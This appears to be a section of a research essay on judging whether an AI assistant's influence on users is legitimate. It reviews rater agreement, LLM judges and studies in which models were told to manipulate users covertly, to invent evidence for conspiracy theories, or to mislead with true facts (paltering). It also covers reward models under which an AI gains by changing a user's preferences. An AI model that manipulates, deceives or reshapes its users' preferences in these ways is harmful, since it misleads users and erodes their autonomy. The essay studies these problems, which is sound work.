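Raters also know much less than Dana does. The transcript doesn't show that the nurse's story reminded her of two neighbors who can't drive, so a rater may think the assistant manipulated her when in fact it led her to a good reason. They could also mistake pressure that somebody asked for, such as an exercise coach's, for bullying.

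### How often do raters agree?

Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts and decide whether the influence in each was legitimate.

| | Rater B: legitimate | Rater B: not legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: legitimate | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: not legitimate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 transcripts, but they would agree on 68% by chance. Each calls 80% of the transcripts legitimate, so if they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "legitimate" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not legitimate" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

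Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, 0.375 is a fairer description than 80% because, as the table shows, both raters objected to only 10 of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them objected to.

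Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had students read 4,000 dialogues from film scripts for *MentalManip* and decide whether each contained manipulation. Three students read each dialogue, and all three agreed on 2,915 of them. The published counts imply that two students agreed about 82% of the time, barely more than in the invented example, yet the kappa was 0.596. The students called roughly two thirds of the dialogues manipulative, which is closer to an even split than in that example, so chance agreement was only about 55%.

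Other teams have set raters similar tasks. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labeled each dialogue from reality television. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify but had trouble with accusations, denials and feigned innocence, perhaps because a reader often can't tell whether a denial is honest. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people labeled AI responses to users who disagreed. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), raters looked for 23 specific kinds of deception in records of AI agents playing a game. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters assessed some of the advice conversations.

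| What people labeled | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film dialogue contains manipulation | Wang and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Whether a reality television dialogue contains manipulation | *SELF-PERCEPT* | 0.43 |
| How manipulative an AI adviser was, from 1 to 5 | *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 0.61 |
| Which tactic the adviser used in a single turn | *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 0.47 |
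| What an AI did with its claim after a user disagreed | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 |
| Whether the AI explicitly apologized | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.91 |
| Specific deceptive acts in a game | *Lies We Can See* | 0.79 |

These figures come from different versions of the statistic, so small differences between them mean little. The 0.61 for AI advisers is also based on just 17 conversations. The two raters gave the same score to only six of them, but the statistic counts close scores as partial agreement.

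Raters agree most about narrow, observable things such as an apology. The raters in these tasks didn't judge whether an influence was legitimate, which is a broader question than whether it contained manipulation, so raters may well agree less about it. Averaging over more raters would help by partly canceling out their individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

### Can a language model do the rating?

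Earlier models often labeled dialogue manipulative when people did not. Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 film dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and judged only 464 of them (34%) to be manipulative.

More recent judges are good at clear cases but poor at hard ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear, expert-labeled examples, but matched human labels on only 57.3% of harder cases.

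Experts also reviewed a small number of the hard cases. On a scale where 0 again means chance agreement, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more stable concept of the cues than the lay raters had. That may be right, but 0.15 is also very low. The hard cases included no obvious negatives, which tends to lower such scores. The verdict on cases like these depends heavily on who rates them.

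A model can also match the usual level of human agreement and still differ from people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the kappa between model and human labels for what the AI did with its claim was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two humans. But when both humans chose the same label out of four, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim. Researchers who want a model to judge Dana's transcript should probably ask it simple questions, such as whether the assistant disclosed who was paying for it.

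Models may also use a rating scale differently than people do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, human raters scored how strongly each AI adviser pursued a hidden aim, and gave an average of 4.54 out of 5 to advisers with manipulative instructions and 1.42 to the others. A model's averages were 2.17 and 1.17. The model also scored the manipulative advisers higher, but a developer who investigated only scores above 3 would probably have missed most of the manipulative conversations.

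### Do manipulative tactics move people further?

If tactics predicted how far people's beliefs would move, developers could estimate an assistant's influence by reading its transcripts. Two large studies tested this.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be benign or harmful, such as pushing risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down.

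GPT-4o, which had also played the adviser, then scored every conversation using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change. The other, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which is unlikely to be due to chance but too weak to be very useful.

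The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating.

| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual change | Average error, in points | Average bias in predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 1.3 points too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 2.8 points too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 2.1 points too high |
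| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | None detectable |

The correlations show that a transcript contains some information about who will change and in which direction, but the prediction errors are less impressive. Predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o's average error was little more than a point lower, while Gemini's and Llama's were slightly higher. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

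Giving the models each participant's age, work, personality and moral values barely helped. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for DeepSeek's model and hardly changed for the others. A questionnaire is apparently a poor substitute for knowing the person, since it would leave out details such as Dana's neighbors.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 10,101 people, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favored one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over. For half of the second group, the model was also instructed to use manipulative cues. For the rest, it was instructed not to deceive them or make up information.

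The researchers looked for cues only in the policy conversations, because they had tested their AI judge on that subject. The percentages below for beliefs and actions come from their published counts for the policy experiments.

| Result | Model told to use manipulative cues | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contained a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
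| Neutral or sympathetic people whose belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Talking to the model had more effect than reading the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be chance. The model told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the other version, but it was not significantly more effective overall. With investments, however, the manipulative instructions helped the model strengthen beliefs that people already leaned toward, and with supplements they made it more effective on both belief measures.

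People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change them where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting. No individual cue was significantly associated with signing or donating.

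Neither study measured endorsement, because both compared an outsider's labels with how far people moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* did reveal the hidden aim to participants and then ask whether it was morally wrong. Having raters predict those answers from the transcripts would test outsiders more directly, though this test would need to correct for chance too. If 80% of participants didn't object, a rater who always predicted "no objection" would be right 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

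### Judging other people and their conclusions

People tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect. *Understanding the third-person perception*, an analysis of 106 studies, found that the effect is robust and doesn't depend on research procedures. Its size varies with how vulnerable the other people seem and how desirable the influence is. For public service announcements, the effect reverses slightly, according to *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*. This is apparently because people like to think that good advice works on them.

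A rater may therefore assume that the nurse's story fooled Dana but would only have given the rater something to think about. An ordinary argument would then look like manipulation. Training raters with vivid examples of manipulation might make this problem worse. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, people thought that bots posing as humans influenced others more than themselves, and the gap grew slightly after they encountered such bots. Researchers can avoid some of the problem by asking raters what the assistant did instead of how much it affected Dana.

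Raters may also judge the conclusion instead of the method. Someone who supports the bus tax may see the nurse's story as a moving illustration, while an opponent may see it as emotional blackmail. Researchers can test for this with two transcripts of the same length that use the same tactics in the same order. In one, the assistant argues for the tax with a cost figure, a forecast and the nurse's story. In the other, it argues against the tax with an equally accurate cost figure and forecast, and a story about a retired man who can barely pay his bills.

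Each rater sees only one randomly chosen transcript, so nobody feels pressure to give matching answers. Before showing the transcript, the researchers ask each rater about the tax itself. The table shows how many raters in this invented example call the influence legitimate.

| Rater's own view | Assistant argues for the tax | Assistant argues against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the tax | 75% | 45% |
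| Opposes the tax | 40% | 70% |

If raters judged only the method, the two figures in each row would be about the same. They differ by 30 points, so the raters' politics strongly affect their judgments. A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents would approve of each transcript 57.5% of the time. A panel with four supporters for every opponent would approve of the first 68% of the time and the second 50% of the time, although the assistant behaved the same way in both.

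A balanced panel removes this difference but not biases that both sides share, and supporters and opponents may both be too tolerant of sad stories. Researchers can run the same test on a language model by giving it each transcript in a separate session. Real conversations would be harder to match than invented ones, since the evidence may favor one side and an honest assistant would then have fewer arguments for the other. Akbulut and colleagues had their model argue for some participants' policies and against others', so conversations like theirs could provide realistic material.

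### A verdict instead of a guess

So far, the outsider has been trying to work out something about Dana. Outside judgment could also be a separate standard of legitimacy, which an influence can fail even if the person approves of it, just as a referee can call a foul even if the fouled player doesn't complain.

Akbulut and colleagues take a similar position on manipulation. In their terms, an AI causes process harm whenever it tries to get around someone's ability to reason, even if the attempt fails, and outcome harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

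An independent standard is attractive because users often give no sign that anything is wrong. In the policy conversations, people rated the model told to manipulate 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other version 4.25. They rated the manipulative model slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70), a small difference given how many more manipulative cues it used. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that when AI tailored its arguments to the individual, people's behavior changed but their evaluations of the AI did not, except that those who received arguments based on their own circumstances felt more influenced.

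But such ratings could have an innocent explanation. People may have noticed the influence and not minded it, and an argument that fits someone's circumstances may be a better argument. An outsider who still objects has to say what was wrong with the influence, which is easy if the assistant made up a story about a nurse but harder if the story was true and well told.

It is also unclear who should set the standard. Experts and lay raters barely agreed about the hard cases, and outsiders have judged flattering AI differently from the people who use it. A panel could enforce its own taste. For example, a religious user might want an assistant to appeal to scripture, which a secular panel might call an illegitimate appeal to authority. The panel should therefore publish its rules in advance and consider what the user asked for. If Dana had told the assistant to make the strongest possible case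 for the tax, its one-sidedness would not be a fault.

She didn't, and the company hid its instruction. A panel could reasonably call that unfair even if Dana stays at 70 and says she doesn't mind. Its verdict wouldn't show that she is wrong about her own view, but it would matter to everyone else in the city who talked to the same assistant, since some of them would mind and most will never find out about the instruction.

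## Is an influence acceptable if the resulting belief is true?

Researchers could check only whether Dana ended up with a true belief, ignoring how the assistant behaved and how she feels about it. Nearly everyone wants their factual beliefs to be accurate. If Dana thinks the tax would cost her $200 a year and the assistant corrects this to the $60 given in the city's budget, she would probably welcome the correction. Researchers could then count the change, without asking her, as one she would endorse.

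Judging an influence by whether the resulting belief is true is appealing largely because it doesn't require asking people whether they endorse the influence. Dana's answers depend on her memory, her pride and the tone of the debriefing, but the facts about the city's budget don't. This approach assumes that people want their beliefs to be true. Few people would choose to be wrong about their taxes, for example, though some would rather not know the result of a genetic test.

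Researchers can check whether the assistant's claims are accurate or whether Dana's resulting belief is accurate, and the two checks can give different results.

| | Dana ends up with a true belief about her cost | Dana ends up with a false belief about her cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's claims are true | It shows her the city's budget, and she concludes that she would pay $60 | It mentions that some households would pay only $10, and she assumes hers is one of them |
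| The assistant's claims are false | It invents a university study that happens to give the right figure | It invents a study that puts her cost at $10 |

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can make beliefs more accurate. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The participants' beliefs therefore became more accurate, and the claims used to change them were almost all true. But the model argued only for the accurate side, so the trial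 couldn't show whether it persuaded people because it was right.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was usually promoting a falsehood.

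The first three experiments, with 2,724 people, used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for, and how many of its supporting claims the fact-check rated false.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
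|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was on average about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. In the first experiment, however, debunking false beliefs moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting them moved only 7% that far.

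Telling the model to be truthful cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of promotion conversations in which the model never really argued for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented were evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

In the fourth experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

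People's ratings did not show that they had been misled. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported a theory they already half believed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but by more after promotion (0.52 compared with 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). The second experiment gave similar results, though the difference in trust was not quite significant. The paper is inconsistent about the overall pattern. Its pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for debunking, while the abstract and discussion say the opposite. Either way, a satisfaction survey would not have reliably identified the people who had been misled.

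### Why the debriefing tested correction

Costello and colleagues debriefed everyone who had talked to a promoting model. This had three steps:

1. Participants read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood.
2. They had a second conversation with a fresh model, which had read the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim.
3. They rated their belief again.

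In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended about 6 points below where it had started. Similarly, belief in the second experiment ended about 3 points below where it had started. These results suggest that such beliefs can be corrected, at least immediately afterwards.

The debriefing was also a second round of persuasion, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people disowned what the AI had done to them. People who had only the debunking conversation moved by 12 points, so we would expect a model that argues against a theory to lower belief in it whether or not the person resents the first conversation. One participant started at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior, rose to 99 after the promoting conversation, and ended at 10. We could just as well ask whether this person endorses the way the second AI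 moved them 89 points in a few minutes.

To test endorsement, the researchers could have given one random group the written notice without the rebuttals, then asked whether they still held the belief and whether they minded how they had formed it. Those who dropped the belief would be reacting to learning that someone had tried to mislead them, rather than to new arguments about planes.

### More persuasive and less accurate

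In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers decided whether the model could lie. An AI can also become less accurate without being told to lie, when someone tries to make it more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

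The instruction that made the model most persuasive was to focus on facts and evidence. Given this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate was 62% rather than 78%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise persuasion from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

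The falsehoods were probably a by-product, not the reason people changed their minds. When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-supported ones and continue with weaker ones. Training some models on examples of successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

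This evidence is only about claims. The participants rated their agreement with political opinions, which have no agreed answer, so nobody could check whether their views moved closer to the truth.

A quiz allows that second check. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-option questions and rewarded correct answers. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

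| Who tried to persuade them | Correct answers when steered toward the right answer | Correct answers when steered toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one, and both changes were larger than those the humans produced. These figures suggest that the truth had no advantage. But people working alone got only 29.8% of questions wrong, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Claude removed about 41% of the errors they would have made and turned about 22% of their right answers into wrong ones, which suggests that the truth did have an advantage.

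People also became slightly warier during the quiz. With each question, they agreed with Claude's wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly.

The quiz is close to an ideal case for using truth as a proxy for endorsement. The questions had correct answers, and the players earned more for giving them, so they wanted to get them right. It's hard to imagine a player endorsing being talked into a wrong answer, but one who learned that Claude was arguing for both right and wrong answers might also object to being talked into a right one.

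### A true belief from invented evidence

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that the tax would cost the average household less than $100 a year. The claim is true. After talking to the assistant, she puts the chance at 90%. Researchers can score her accuracy by squared error, which is the square of the difference between her probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

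- before the conversation: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25
- after the conversation: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

A lower score is better, so her belief has improved a great deal. But an assistant could have moved her from 50% to 90% either by showing her the city's budget and explaining how to read it, or by inventing a university study. The score is 0.01 in both cases, because the formula includes only her probability and whether the claim is true.

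Researchers can use a score to detect a dishonest assistant if they average it over many claims. Suppose an assistant argues for whatever its clients pay it to say and always moves users from 50% to 90% confidence in the claim. If half of the claims are false, users' error is 0.01 on the true claims and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 on the false ones. The average is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they started with. But an assistant that invents evidence only for conclusions that happen to be true would average 0.01, the same as an honest one that moved people equally far.

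In experiments, too, people sometimes accept true conclusions for bad reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, then had them discuss some of their answers with an adviser. In one conversation, a human adviser convinced the other person of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning, which counted as a success under the accuracy score.

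People also can't tell from an AI's accuracy alone whether it made a mistake or lied. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, one group had an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and they learned the correct answer each time. They knew the adviser was often wrong, but thought it about equally likely that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). It had in fact been instructed to mislead them. Dana would presumably feel very differently about being misled on purpose than about an honest error.

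Even if the invented study left Dana with a true belief, that belief now rests on something that doesn't exist. If she finds that out, she may go back to thinking the tax is expensive. The study may also have given her several other beliefs, which the researchers didn't score and which she may repeat to her neighbors. Her wish for accurate beliefs is a reason to expect that she would approve of her new view, but not that she would approve of how she was led to it.

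Researchers can catch the invented study by checking the assistant's claims as well as Dana's final belief. This takes little work now that models can do much of the fact-checking, but the assistant could still mislead her without saying anything false.

### Misleading people with true facts

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, it could still raise belief in conspiracy theories. In the conversations where it argued for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie. In the two experiments without that instruction, among conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out the suspicious details of an event, leave out the ordinary explanation and let the person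 draw the conclusion.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that explains how vaccine production is causing the climate crisis. The AI names freeze-drying and chromatography, which manufacturers do use. There is no evidence that either produces significant greenhouse gas emissions, but a reader who looks them up will find that they exist and may take that as confirmation. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 true or false statements before and after AI feedback. Explanations that defended the wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. These deceptive explanations were less convincing when their reasoning didn't logically support the conclusion, so people could partly resist bad logic, though not bad premises.

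Dana's assistant could tell her that bus ridership rose by 30% last year and not mention that it had halved the year before. A fact-checker would pass the claim. To find out that it had misled her, researchers would have to ask her how many people she believes ride the buses now compared with two years ago.

### Questions without an answer key

The proxy doesn't apply to much of what changed in Dana. Her support for the tax rose from 50 to 70, but there is no correct level of support to compare that with, and no budget shows how much she should care about the nurse. Even if value judgments can be true or false, as some philosophers think, researchers have no agreed list of the true ones. They could sensibly score her beliefs about cost and ridership and use other measures for the rest, but the rest may be what matters most to her vote. Deliberative polls can at least be used on such questions,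 because they don't require a correct answer.

The evaluator also has to know the truth already. That is no problem for the moon landing, but some people in the conspiracy experiments named the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and anyone who scores a change in that belief is taking a side in an open dispute. The accuracy of the ridership forecast will be known, but not until years after the vote. If Dana's researchers score her against the city's own forecast in the meantime, they are measuring whether she agrees with the city.

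Users are in a worse position than evaluators to judge whether an AI is right. Jones and colleagues compared people who learned the correct answer after each conversation with people who didn't. With feedback, people trusted a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the accurate AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people could not tell from the conversation alone which AI was accurate. Outside a laboratory, people often ask an AI because they don't know the answer, and feedback may come late, as with financial advice, or never, as with many questions about politics, history or other people.

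A truth check is therefore most dependable as a proxy when the developer already has a reliable answer, but it is least needed then because the developer can simply have the assistant give that answer. Questions on which reasonable people disagree about the facts are harder, because whoever writes the answer key has to settle the disagreement.

### False beliefs that people are glad to hold

Even so, checking accuracy can reveal problems that asking people misses. A person who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory, and thinks the AI argued well and told them a lot they didn't know, would probably say they approve of the change. So would many of the Claude users who never regretted their false beliefs. Someone who compares the belief with the evidence can see the problem at once.

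A researcher who marks a false belief as an error is usually still estimating what the person would endorse, not overruling them. The participant whose belief that planes spray chemicals rose from 49 to 99 presumably didn't want to believe it whether or not it was true. People who worry about a government plot want to know if there is one, so a false belief goes against a wish they already have. The researcher is more likely to be overruling people when they value a belief for reasons other than its truth, such as a patient's slightly exaggerated confidence in her recovery. If she would rather keep that confidence than have an accurate estimate, marking it as an error applies a standard she doesn't share.

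A false belief is therefore a good reason to doubt that Dana would endorse the change if she understood it, but a true belief doesn't show that she would. She could still object to the invented professor or to the company that paid for him.

People also may not fully stand behind the false beliefs they report. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised the share who would post in support by about 9 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini 3 Pro made no clear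 difference. Yet all three had raised private belief considerably. These people may have been less sure of their new view than their ratings suggested, or they may have been just as sure but didn't want their friends to know, since a post supporting a conspiracy theory can damage someone's reputation and a post against one usually can't.

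## What if the judgment of endorsement was itself influenced?

The problem of circularity is that an influence can change both a person's view and the standards, trust or information they later use to judge it. For example, someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory through a chatbot but won't post about it may still have doubts that the chatbot didn't affect. A more thorough influence would remove those doubts too, and the person would then sincerely approve of the new belief.

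A person's approval of how an AI influenced them is informative only if they would be less likely to approve after a bad influence than after a good one. Suppose half of all persuasive conversations are fair and half are manipulative, and people approve of 90% of the fair ones and 30% of the manipulative ones. Three quarters of approvals are then for fair conversations. If the manipulative conversations also lower people's standards, so that people approve of 85% of those conversations, the share falls to 51%, and we can learn almost nothing from an approval about which kind of conversation someone had.

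The regress, in which each approval needs a further approval, would arise even if nobody had interfered with Dana. But circularity depends on what a particular influence did to her, so researchers can partly investigate it.

### Three ways to change the judge

An influence can change a person's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations with another chatbot for comparison. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7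 two weeks later, though this result comes from only 26 people. High ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

If Dana's assistant first persuaded her that small deceptions are fine in a good cause, she might well forgive it for inventing the nurse.

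AI can also change how much people trust it. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, people trusted AI more after it had misled them. Sharma and colleagues found real conversations in which users deferred to Claude to an extreme degree, calling it "Master", asking its permission for routine decisions and writing things like "you know better than me". We can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude caused this deference, but if these users wanted to know whether Claude had treated them fairly, they would presumably ask Claude.

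Finally, an influence can change the evidence a person uses to judge it. Suppose the assistant describes the new bus lines but never mentions a cheaper plan to run the existing buses later at night. When researchers ask Dana whether she got a fair picture, she relies on what she knows about the tax, most of which came from the assistant.

Debriefing works best against changed evidence, because the researchers can tell Dana about the cheaper plan. It helps with changed trust only if she believes the researchers over the assistant. It may not help with changed values at all, as Beth's case showed.

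### Which self should the system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total reward. The function that assigns rewards stays fixed.

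Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change by adding a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action in the same situation can earn a different reward later.

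In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. He initially scores being shown this content at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, so somebody has to decide which version's scores count.

A similar example with Dana shows why that decision matters. She uses the assistant for four weeks, and each week it can either campaign for the tax or just answer her questions. One week of campaigning persuades her permanently. The table shows her score for each kind of week, with numbers invented for this example.

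| What the assistant does that week | Score from Dana before persuasion | Score from Dana after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for the tax | −4 | +3 |
| Only answers questions | +1 | 0 |

The initial Dana prefers answers and the persuaded Dana prefers campaigning. The four-week totals therefore depend on who judges.

| Who judges | Total for campaigning | Total for answering questions | What the assistant should do |
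|---|---|---|---|
| The initial Dana | −16 | 4 | Answer questions |
| The final Dana | 12 | 4 | Campaign |
| Dana as she is each week | 5 | 4 | Campaign |

The second row compares scores from two different versions of Dana, because the assistant's choice of how to act determines which one judges it. If the assistant campaigns, the final Dana has been persuaded and gives it 3 points for each of the four weeks. If it only answers questions, nothing persuades her, so the final Dana is the same as the initial one and gives it 4 points in total.

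In the third row, campaigning loses 4 points in the first week and then gains 3 points in each of the next three weeks. Over three weeks, it would total 2 points, compared with 3 for answering questions, so an assistant that planned for three weeks would not campaign. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two selves and a permanent change. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximizes moment-by-moment scores and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

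Planning over shorter periods doesn't reliably prevent bad influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that planned only one step ahead would choose it.

Judging by the initial self seems safest here only because Dana started out unpersuaded. If the developer had first recorded her preferences after a campaign, an assistant following the same rule would keep campaigning. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that personalized assistants target the preferences they currently infer for a user and fail to account for later changes.

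Serving a person's initial preferences can even make them miserable later. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that requires agreement among all the selves a person could become. A policy passes only if every self would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. If answering questions counts as doing nothing, the initial Dana vetoes the campaign. But this rule is very cautious, and in Bob's case it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable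 influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The scores can't show which Dana is right, either. Suppose the assistant instead spends the four weeks nagging her to do physiotherapy exercises, with the same scores. She hates the first week and is glad of the others, and most people would now side with the final Dana. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make Bob's transformation look desirable.

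### Endorsement from the final state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern how they do it. They propose five constraints on a system's behavior, one of which is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens over the period, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how much a person with those final preferences would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate.

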